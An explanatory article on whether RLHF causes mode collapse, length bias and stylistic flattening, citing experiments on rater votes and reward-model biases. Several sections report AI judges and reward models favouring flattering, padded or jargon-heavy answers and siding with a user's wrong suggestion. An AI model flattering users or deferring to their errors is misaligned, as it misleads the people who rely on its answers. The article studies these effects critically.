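# Mode collapse, length bias and stylistic flattening as side effects of RLHF

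## What preference training is and the three effects in question

Researchers and users commonly blame three changes in the output of large language models on training with human preferences. In mode collapse, a model gives nearly the same reply each time it gets the same request. In length bias, replies run long, and in stylistic flattening, the prose takes on a manner that readers recognise. Developers use preference training to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. People compare answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those they chose. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits with the success of ChatGPT. It is hard to tell whether RLHF causes these effects, because an assistant also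 goes through other kinds of training.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw yields a token that marks the end. Engineers call this drawing sampling. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

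$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the model, x is the prompt, y is the answer, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it. For any prompt, the model defines a distribution over all possible answers. A user usually sees a single draw from it, so a narrow distribution and a wide one can look the same in one conversation.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution during sampling. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the chance of picking the most probable token approaches 100%.

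Raising the sampling temperature does little to fix repetitive answers when a model gives one token nearly all the probability. A token with 99% probability at T = 1, and a single rival at 1%, still has about 96% at T = 1.4. Higher temperatures also raise the probability of the thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, so the text becomes incoherent before it becomes varied. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the writer Gwern's website, calls the setting useless on such models and describes the distribution as the same at all temperatures. The example shows that the distribution does change, but the practical complaint is fair.

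### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text. Lambert gives the example of prompting Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, fragments of legislation and a note on the calendar for 2009, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops. Post-training is everything developers do to get from the first behaviour to the second.

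Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and continues the original next-token training on them, so that the model learns to imitate the answers. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, uses comparisons instead. According to Lambert, the main difference is that SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a specific text, while RLHF scores a whole response and also supplies examples of what to avoid. A more recent addition, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards the model when a program confirms that its mathematical answer is correct or that its code passes a test, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste.

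*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard early recipe, which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 33,000 for collecting comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which partly explains why the method spread.

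Later recipes are larger and more complicated. Tülu 3 used roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and then 10,000 prompts for RLVR. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 went through large-scale RLVR, another round of SFT on some 800,000 examples, and a final stage that mixed verifiable and preference-based rewards. In 2026, some developers train separate specialist models, nine in the case of Kimi K3, and merge their skills into one model.

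The SFT examples for Tülu 3 were mostly synthetic and came from models such as GPT-4o that had already been post-trained. Habits that began in one company's preference tuning can therefore reach another company's model through imitation, which matters when assigning blame for them. *Generative AI mode collapse* makes the same point about ChatGPT, whose output developers have widely used to train competing models.

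### The reward model and the objective

Human raters are too slow to judge every answer that a model produces during training. RLHF replaces them with a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers fit it with a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, which turns two scores into the chance that a rater picks one answer over the other:

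$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

P is the probability that a rater who sees prompt x prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂, r(x, y) is the score of answer y, and Δ is the gap between the two scores. The probability depends only on this gap. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when y₁ scores 1 point higher, and about 88% when y₁ scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

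A probability suits the data better than a fixed verdict because raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yielded 36 comparisons. The resulting score applies to one answer at a time and does not depend on whether the model gave the previous user the same reply.

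The last step trains the language model to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

D is the collection of training prompts, and π is the model in training. The first term, 𝔼, is the average score of π's answers to prompts drawn from D. The reference model π_ref is the model before this step, normally the SFT model. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y | x) divided by π_ref(y | x). The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to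 π_ref.

Suppose the reference model tells eight jokes equally often, and training shifts it to telling one of them every time. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08, and the penalty is 2.08β. The shift improves the training objective only if that joke's reward is more than 2.08β above the average of the eight. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves diversity by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. The designers of these methods therefore knew about the risk of collapse and used the penalty to guard against it.

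Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the same objective but uses its exact solution to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The developer can then train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training.

### The three effects

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on a few of the many acceptable answers to a prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of five requests for a joke about coffee, all answered with a joke in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged". Three requests for a story about a bear all produced openings in which an old bear "ambled through" a misty or autumnal forest. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term in much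 the same way, for probability that concentrates on a narrow set of preferred responses and reduces semantic diversity, which is how much the answers differ in meaning rather than wording.

Any such definition needs a standard of comparison, and researchers do not all choose the same one. Zhang and colleagues mostly compare an assistant with its base model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's answers with a target set and defines collapse as answers that resemble one another more than those in the target set do. By that standard, some models are too varied. A base model that produces irrelevant calendar entries has diverse output, but few people would want to restore that diversity. The fair comparison is with the range of *good* answers, which is much harder to measure.

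Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their extra content justifies. InstructGPT already showed the effect of this bias. Ouyang and colleagues list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among its remaining faults. A word count alone cannot establish the bias, because some of the extra length may be useful. Lambert compares an early model's one-sentence advice on sleeping better with a modern reply that has headings, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for every day and a closing rule of thumb. The longer reply adds advice, such as getting light in the morning, but also restates part of it at the end.

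Stylistic flattening is the replacement of varied or individual ways of writing by one default manner. *Generative AI mode collapse* reports that models write rhyming verse even when a user asks for a poem without rhyme, and it also reports the general sameness that users call "ChatGPTese". Flattening and mode collapse often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model could tell five different coffee jokes in the same chirpy voice, or retell one joke in five voices. Lambert's lecture slides, by contrast, describe preference tuning as making the model "richer and more flexible", which is reasonable if the starting point is a stiff SFT model.

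### When narrowing does harm

Some narrowing is the purpose of the training. If a user asks for the sum of 17 and 25, the model should put all the probability on 42. Rafailov and colleagues give a less obvious case, a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that faithfully imitates human text might repeat it in half of its answers, which an assistant should not do. Similarly, a model that assigns a claim an 80% probability should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four conversations and "no" in the fifth.

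The case is different when many answers are equally good. When Zhang and colleagues directly asked a model to name a US state, it said California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. Each answer is correct, so a user who asks once loses nothing. The lack of variety is a problem for people who need a range of answers, such as a researcher simulating a population, a teacher generating practice problems, or a thousand people who each ask for a story. Most of the dispute over these effects concerns requests of this kind.

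### Where the term came from

"Mode collapse" originally described a failure in image generators. A generative adversarial network trains one network to produce pictures and another to tell them from real ones. The first network can succeed by producing little besides a few pictures that fool the second, even though the training data is far more varied. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution, and a collapsed generator covers only a few of the peaks.

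The pseudonymous researcher Janus applied the term to language models in 2022, in a long post about OpenAI's model text-davinci-002. When asked whether bugs are real, the model tended to reply that there was no one answer. When asked for a random number up to 100, it heavily favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. The evidence was informal, and a reader who reran the question about bugs got the evasive reply in only about 36% of samples, but the pattern was clear enough for the term to catch on. Janus originally attributed the pattern to RLHF in the post's title, and Zhang and colleagues cite the post, along with two later papers, for the claim that methods like RLHF can cause mode collapse.

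That turned out to be wrong about the model in question, text-davinci-002. A footnote to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had already disclosed that the InstructGPT models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the published one. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, text-davinci-002 was made by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly scored model outputs, and only its successor, text-davinci-003, was a true RLHF model. Janus published a correction and changed the title.

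The correction removes the most famous early example of RLHF, in the strict sense, narrowing a model, and it shows that narrow output alone doesn't prove a model was trained with RLHF. When another reader put the random-number question to text-davinci-003, the answers looked closer to the base model's than to text-davinci-002's, the reverse of what the original title would predict. Human preferences may still have contributed, because people chose which outputs text-davinci-002 should imitate, and those outputs came from earlier OpenAI models, some of which may have had RLHF themselves. The correction also doesn't show that SFT inherently narrows a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that SFT can leave a model's outputs too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

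A case against RLHF therefore has to examine each stage of the process. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation, and each stage is a possible source of the side effects. Raters may favour familiar, long or neatly formatted answers for reasons unrelated to quality. The reward model turns their choices into scores, and may copy or exaggerate those preferences. Policy optimisation then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. The KL penalty limits this push, but a slight preference among raters can still become a reply that the model gives nearly every time. Readers can't tell from the finished text whether a tendency came from the raters, was added by the optimisation, or was present before any preference tuning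 began.

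## What human raters prefer

Some of the tendencies that people blame on RLHF appear in human judgements before anyone fits a reward model to them. Paid annotators, who label the datasets that developers train on, and volunteers, who vote on public websites that rank models, both lean towards longer answers. Annotators also seem to lean towards predictable text. It is harder to tell how much of this is bias and how much is a fair judgement of quality.

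### Familiar text

Zhang and colleagues call raters' tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text among equally correct answers typicality bias. They tested for it on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful.

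Their measure of typicality came from base models. For each answer they computed the average log-probability per token, which is high when most of the words are ones the base model would have predicted. They then fitted this formula:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here r is the reward that the ratings imply, r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the base model and ε is noise. The weight that raters give to typicality is α, which would be zero if they ignored it. The fitted weight was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a weight of 0.57 means that raters prefer an answer one unit higher on the likelihood scale to an equally useful one about 64% of the time.

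The hypothesis draws on psychology that predates language models. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like things simply because they have seen them often. Research on processing fluency suggests that people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to take in. Zhang and colleagues also cite work on schema congruity, which holds that people accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe. All of these predict a positive α. But the HelpSteer test measured only ratings and likelihoods, so it can't identify which mechanism is at work, if any.

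The regression result could also be explained by typical text often being better text. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, better organised or closer to what the user asked. Clumsy grammar and odd digressions make an answer less likely, and raters have good reason to mark them down. Length may also contribute, because later words in a long answer are often easier to predict from the earlier ones. The regression attributes all of these effects to typicality unless the correctness rating already captures them. Processing fluency makes a preference for typicality even harder to separate from a preference for quality, because being easy to read is a real merit in an answer.

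The formula and the test also measure likelihood differently. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which falls with every added token, so a positive α would favour short answers. The test used an average per token, which has no such effect. Zhang and colleagues later use the formula as written to argue that typicality bias narrows a trained model's output, so the test is good evidence that raters favour likely wording, but weaker evidence for the exact size of α in that argument.

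### Length and formatting in public votes

The best-known source of public votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. The voters are volunteers rather than trained labellers, so their choices are evidence of public taste and may not match the labels used to train any particular model.

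In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site introduced a correction known as style control. It adds differences in style to the differences in strength between models:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z lists the differences in style between their answers, and γ holds a weight for each difference. The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together. For each feature, such as length in tokens, LMSYS divided the difference between the answers by their sum and then rescaled the result. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal (0.02 before rescaling), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (0.33).

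Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the exercise in April 2025 with emoji and tone as extra features. The weights had hardly moved:

| Feature | August 2024 | August 2024, length left out | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

A weight of 0.249 means that, between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale wins about 56% of the time. The other features add less than one percentage point each. They look more important when the regression leaves out length, because long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. Tone had a modest effect of its own, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the raw votes.

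Even small style weights can change the ranking when many models have similar scores. With style control on, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the style-controlled ranking has been the site's default since May 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from July 2025, described the style weights as fairly stable over time, but they don't carry over to every kind of task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site went back to uncorrected scores in August 2025 as the default for answers based on web search, where style had different effects.

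*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. It analyses 128,317 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, and uses a language model to score every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. When two answers had the same accuracy score and other features, one that was a standard deviation longer won 60% of the time. The paper measures length differently from Arena, so the gap between 56% and 60% does not show a trend. An answer that scored 10 for accuracy won only 57% of the time against one that scored 7, though an answer that scored 7 won 73% of the time against one that scored 3.

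French voters show the same preferences. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In a regression that included all their measures, a one-standard-deviation increase in length raised an answer's odds of winning by 8.3%, and a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text raised them by 11%. If two answers were otherwise equal, the longer one would win about 52% of the time, and the one with more bold text about 53%, given a difference of one standard deviation.

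The largest stable effect in the French data was for varied vocabulary, at 16.8%, measured by the share of different words in each 50-word stretch of an answer. This is in slight tension with typicality bias, since repeated words are easier to predict. Both results can be true if voters like varied wording inside an otherwise conventional answer. The measure applies to one answer at a time, so it doesn't show whether voters want different answers from one conversation to the next.

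### Length in a training dataset

The preference for length looks weaker in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, one of the datasets that developers train on. It contains about 160,800 training pairs in which a person chose between two replies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that the preferred versions averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a gap of roughly three words. The paper's sample entries include the whole conversation, most of which is identical in both versions, so those three words are a larger share of the final reply than the averages suggest.

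Raters can choose the longer reply more often than not even when preferred replies are only slightly longer on average. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters preferred the longer reply in 58% of the pairs in its test data, which came from HH-RLHF. That dataset mixes ordinary requests with conversations about drinking, cruel pranks and other risky subjects, where a longer reply may contain more bad advice. Averaging over both kinds of conversation could therefore understate the preference for length in ordinary requests.

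### Is a taste for longer answers a bias?

Neither a positive weight on length nor a word count establishes length bias, because what makes an answer longer can also make it better. LMSYS gave the example of writing out the steps in an answer to a reasoning question.

Two findings from Zilinskas and colleagues support this more charitable view. First, a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% for answers below the median length, but by only 6.3% for those above it. This is what one would expect if readers want enough detail and then stop caring about length. Second, the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests that involve no voting, fell from 0.72 to 0.70 after a correction for formatting, and to 0.64 after one that also covered length and language. If length and formatting merely distracted voters, correcting for them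 should have raised the correlation. Only 38 models appeared in both rankings, and the first drop is well within chance, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that style control uncovers a model's true ability.

Raters' preference for longer answers also depends on the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues summarised each prompt with a few numerical scores, and a one-standard-deviation rise in one of them increased the longer answer's win rate from 60% to 66%. Raters have good reason to prefer the longer reply when the user asks for a detailed explanation.

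The case for calling the preference for longer answers a bias starts with the errors that voters miss. In the model that Fradkin and colleagues fitted, an answer with an accuracy score of 7 would narrowly beat one with a perfect 10 if it were a standard deviation longer. The accuracy score doesn't measure completeness, so voters may partly be rewarding useful detail. Even so, a preference that can outweigh factual errors is hard to defend unless the reader knows about the errors and accepts them.

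Voters often don't know whether an answer is accurate. In July 2026 Arena published an audit of more than 2 million factual claims from its battles, and found only a weak positive correlation between a model's popularity and its accuracy. In ordinary chat, 87% of the claims were true. At that rate, an answer with five claims contains 0.65 false ones on average, and an answer with ten contains 1.3. Arena notes that a long answer can look comprehensive and win the vote while adding errors, but says that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do". In its help page, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena argues that people would choose an informative answer that is 90% true over a sparse one that is entirely true, except when the stakes are extremely high.

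The voting format may add to the problem. A rater who sees two answers side by side can spot the point that the shorter one left out, and usually doesn't need to use either one. Someone who receives one long answer at work has to read it, and never sees the shorter one that would have been enough. The appeal of formatting seems to depend more on first impressions than the appeal of length does. In the French votes, the boost from bold text fell from 15.8% after one exchange to 3.1% after several, while the boost from length fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, a change that could be due to chance. People decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of voters may differ in other ways.

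Raters probably prefer longer answers partly on merit and partly out of bias, and we can't tell from these votes how much each contributes. Separating them would require an experiment that changes an answer's length but not its content. Researchers have edited answers in similar ways, partly to compare human raters with reward models.

### Many raters, one score

A standard reward model receives no information about who is asking. Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters always prefer an answer with a table and the other 40 always prefer plain prose. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the table a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. It would give the same lead if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and each chose the table 60% of the time. If the assistant always uses a table, 40 people in the first case get the answer they like less every time, while nobody in the second case loses much.

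Users' tastes seem to be divided on some features. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a user with average tastes prefers an answer with a table 54% of the time, but that 42% of users prefer answers without one. They also estimate that 46% dislike emoji, although the average taste slightly favours emoji. Only 9% prefer shorter answers. Pooling everyone's preferences therefore misrepresents a large minority on tables and emoji but relatively few people on length, at least among those who choose to vote on Arena.

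Fradkin and colleagues estimated these percentages with a statistical model rather than by counting people. They treated each vote as if it came from a different person, assumed that preferences for each feature are normally distributed, and calculated the share of the distribution below zero. Some of the variation may come from the same person wanting a table on one occasion and a paragraph on another. In that case, the pooled score leaves out differences between occasions rather than between people, and a reward model could infer some of them from the prompt.

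Fradkin and colleagues also simulated the benefit of knowing each user's tastes. Among ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best choice for the average user, but one of the other nine was best for 53% of users. They then tested two ways of choosing among the ten models' answers to each prompt. The answer chosen by average tastes beat Gemini's 54% of the time, and the answer chosen by the individual user's tastes beat it 65% of the time. Having ten answers to choose from raises both figures, and the users were simulated, but the difference between the figures roughly measures what people lose when a system serves only the average taste.

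## How reward models exaggerate rater preferences

A reward model learns from raters' choices, but the data don't include their reasons. If the preferred answer was correct, clear and formatted as a list, the data don't show which of these qualities led the rater to choose it. Training adjusts the model's scores to predict the choices, using any feature that improves the prediction. Lists are much easier to detect than true claims, so if raters mildly prefer lists, the model can learn to score them higher almost always.

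### How a cheap feature enters the score

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse a simplified case. They divide an answer's features into core features, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which don't. The predicted gap in reward between the two answers in a training pair is then a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,(\theta_c \cdot \Delta\phi_c + \theta_s \cdot \Delta\phi_s)$$

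Here y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. Δφ_c and Δφ_s are the differences between the two answers in core and spurious features, θ_c and θ_s are the weights that training has added to those features, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The analysis concerns DPO, but it should carry over to reward models because they fit this gap with the same Bradley–Terry formula.

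A reward model can give weight to a spurious feature because raters like the feature itself, such as lists, or because the feature accompanies quality. If careful answers tend to be long, the model rewards length partly in place of care, even if no rater is interested in length. Both effects depend on what kind of pairs the dataset contains, so adding more pairs of the same kind won't remove them.

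Using a reward model can exaggerate rater preferences even when the model fits them perfectly. If raters choose the answer with a table 60% of the time, the model correctly scores that answer slightly higher. But a developer who uses the scores to pick between two otherwise equal answers will pick the table every time. Some of the exaggeration therefore comes from always picking the higher-scoring answer. The rest comes from reward models that give a feature more weight than raters do, and measuring that takes an experiment.

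### Changing one feature at a time

Long answers often contain lists, and answers with lists often contain jargon, so correlations can't show which feature a reward model responds to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, edited answers to separate these features. They used 100 questions for each of five features: length, structure (lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. In a sample answer about exercise, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis" in the jargon version.

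Three people judged each pair, and the miscalibration rate is the share of pairs that a model ranked differently from the majority. The table gives averages for four reward models trained on the same public dataset, Skywork, and how those averages changed after a retraining experiment described below.

| Feature | Miscalibration rate | Change after retraining, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | over 50% | −22.8 |
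| Jargon | over 50% | −17.1 |
| Length | about 44% or less (implied by the average) | −3.4 |
| Flattery | 41% | +3.8 |
| Structure | 13–15% | +4.7 |

The reward models and people disagreed on only 13–15% of the pairs for structure because both usually chose the version with a list. The models chose it 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Two judges who each picked the list at random at that rate would disagree on 19% of the pairs, so 13–15% is not much better than chance. For flattery, the models and people also chose the edited version at similar rates, but they disagreed on 41% of the pairs. A reward model can therefore favour a feature about as often as people do and still reward it in the wrong responses.

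Jargon is a clearer case of exaggeration. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any, compared with 65.5% for lists. On the edited pairs, the reward models favoured jargon much more often than people did. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

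Because the experiment changed the input, it shows that the scores respond to the edits, but each edit may have changed more than one thing. In the paper's sample of a longer answer, "reduces stress" became "notable reductions in cortisol levels", which adds jargon as well as length. The link to the training data is only a loose correlation, since lists had the bigger lead in the data but the smaller miscalibration.

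In the retraining experiment, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerated the feature, and trained the reward models further on them. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no loss on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models give the better answer the higher score. New data can therefore change the weight on a feature, though this doesn't prove that the old data created that weight. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and flattery, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection, because the reward models had not overvalued those features to begin with. With 100 questions per feature, changes of 3 to 5 points could also be due to chance.

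### How little biased data it takes

In an earlier experiment, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that training data can give a reward model a preference for formatting. They started from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs and deleted every pair that contained the format they were testing, either bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. After training a reward model on each mixture, they measured how often it scored a formatted answer above an unformatted copy. A neutral model would do so 50% of the time.

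| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text wins | Lists win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition of biased data was no more than about 100 pairs. But the conditions made the bias easy to learn. In the filtered data, no response with a list lost its comparison, and the responses in each added pair differed only in format, so only format could explain the label. Ordinary datasets contain counterexamples. The experiment shows how readily a reward model picks up a superficial feature, but it doesn't measure how much bias a typical dataset produces.

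Public reward models of the time had strong format preferences. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took 200 real answers for each format, removed the formatting, and compared the results with the originals. A reward model called FsfairX scored the bold version higher 95.5% of the time, the list version 68.5%, and the emoji version only 15%. After another group retrained FsfairX to reduce several other biases, the figure fell to 77.5% for bold text but rose to 84% for lists.

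When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used their reward models to label answers for DPO, the reward models' preferences carried over to the trained language model, which wrote more bold text and lists. This happened even with the reward model trained on the filtered data. The effect was stronger when training repeatedly generated and scored new answers than when it used one fixed batch.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case in a commercial product, ChatGPT, which had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of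 its mentions of "goblin".

The creatures also became more common during training without the Nerdy prompt, in nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because later SFT data included model outputs that contained it. The evidence is strong but correlational, since the audit compared existing answers and didn't edit them. OpenAI later removed the signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the account includes no clean test of the fix. The bias came from a reward that OpenAI had designed for one personality rather than from a general taste among raters.

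### AI judges as a source of labels

Developers now get many preference labels by asking a strong language model which answer is better. A reward model trained on these labels can pick up the AI judge's preferences as well as people's. In tests by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87% and the one with emoji 87%. The human votes they examined showed no such preference for links or emoji. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

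Some mistakes by AI judges are plain errors that a better model would fix, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "bias" only for verdicts that change when only irrelevant features change. In one of their examples, one answer correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the other claims the opposite and cites a made-up authority, the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)". They added 12 kinds of bias to answers from a human-labelled dataset, used a strong model to discard cases where the edit had changed which answer was better, and counted only pairs the judge had got right before the edit. Biases appeared both in the 11 judges that write out a verdict and in the 7 that output a score, as reward models do.

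The size of the bias depends on the judge and its instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style bias from 0.10 to 0.76 before correction, and verbosity bias that varies by model family, so a correction tuned on one company's judge may not work on another's. GPT-4 showed weaker format preferences in UltraFeedback, a dataset where it rated honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest that asking about these specific qualities reduced the effect of format on the ratings, though the datasets they compared also differed in other ways.

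AI labels also have advantages. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an agreement rate of 81% for human annotators without AI tools, 87% for people combined with language models, and 93% when the combined system also retrieved similar examples. Language models with tools were especially useful for checking objective answers. A developer who moves from human to AI labels may therefore get more accurate judgments of facts, but also labels that favor flattery and emoji more strongly.

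*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes using a small set of human labels to correct a larger set of AI labels. This can help where the AI judge and the human raters differ, but it can't remove a preference they share, such as the one for longer answers, because it treats the human labels as the standard.

### Some newer reward models penalise length

Some of the best public reward models no longer favour long answers, contrary to the usual account. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. They measured how often each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, with and without the padding. If length had no influence,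 the two rates would be the same.

The oldest of the five, a reward model based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually favoured the correct answer when it was padded. Several of the newer models were instead more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that these efforts can overcorrect. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the padded versions, so some of the penalty may be deserved if it introduced mistakes.

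A simple correlation would not have shown this. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, still tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, a broad test set, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and score. But in a varied collection, longer answers may well be better. The padding experiment is a better test of bias because it changes the length while keeping the solution the same.

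Length is only one of several problems. When a correct answer began with doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. The newer models favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 58% of cases where they had otherwise scored the right answer highest, and DeBERTa did so in 63%.

Fein and colleagues also checked whether reward scores depend on which language model's style an answer resembles. For each of ten language models, they measured how predictable each answer was to that model compared with the others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some models. A reward model that favours one language model's phrasing could contribute to stylistic flattening by teaching that phrasing to another. But they did not edit the answers to change only their style, so some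 of the correlation may reflect quality.

### Correcting a reward model

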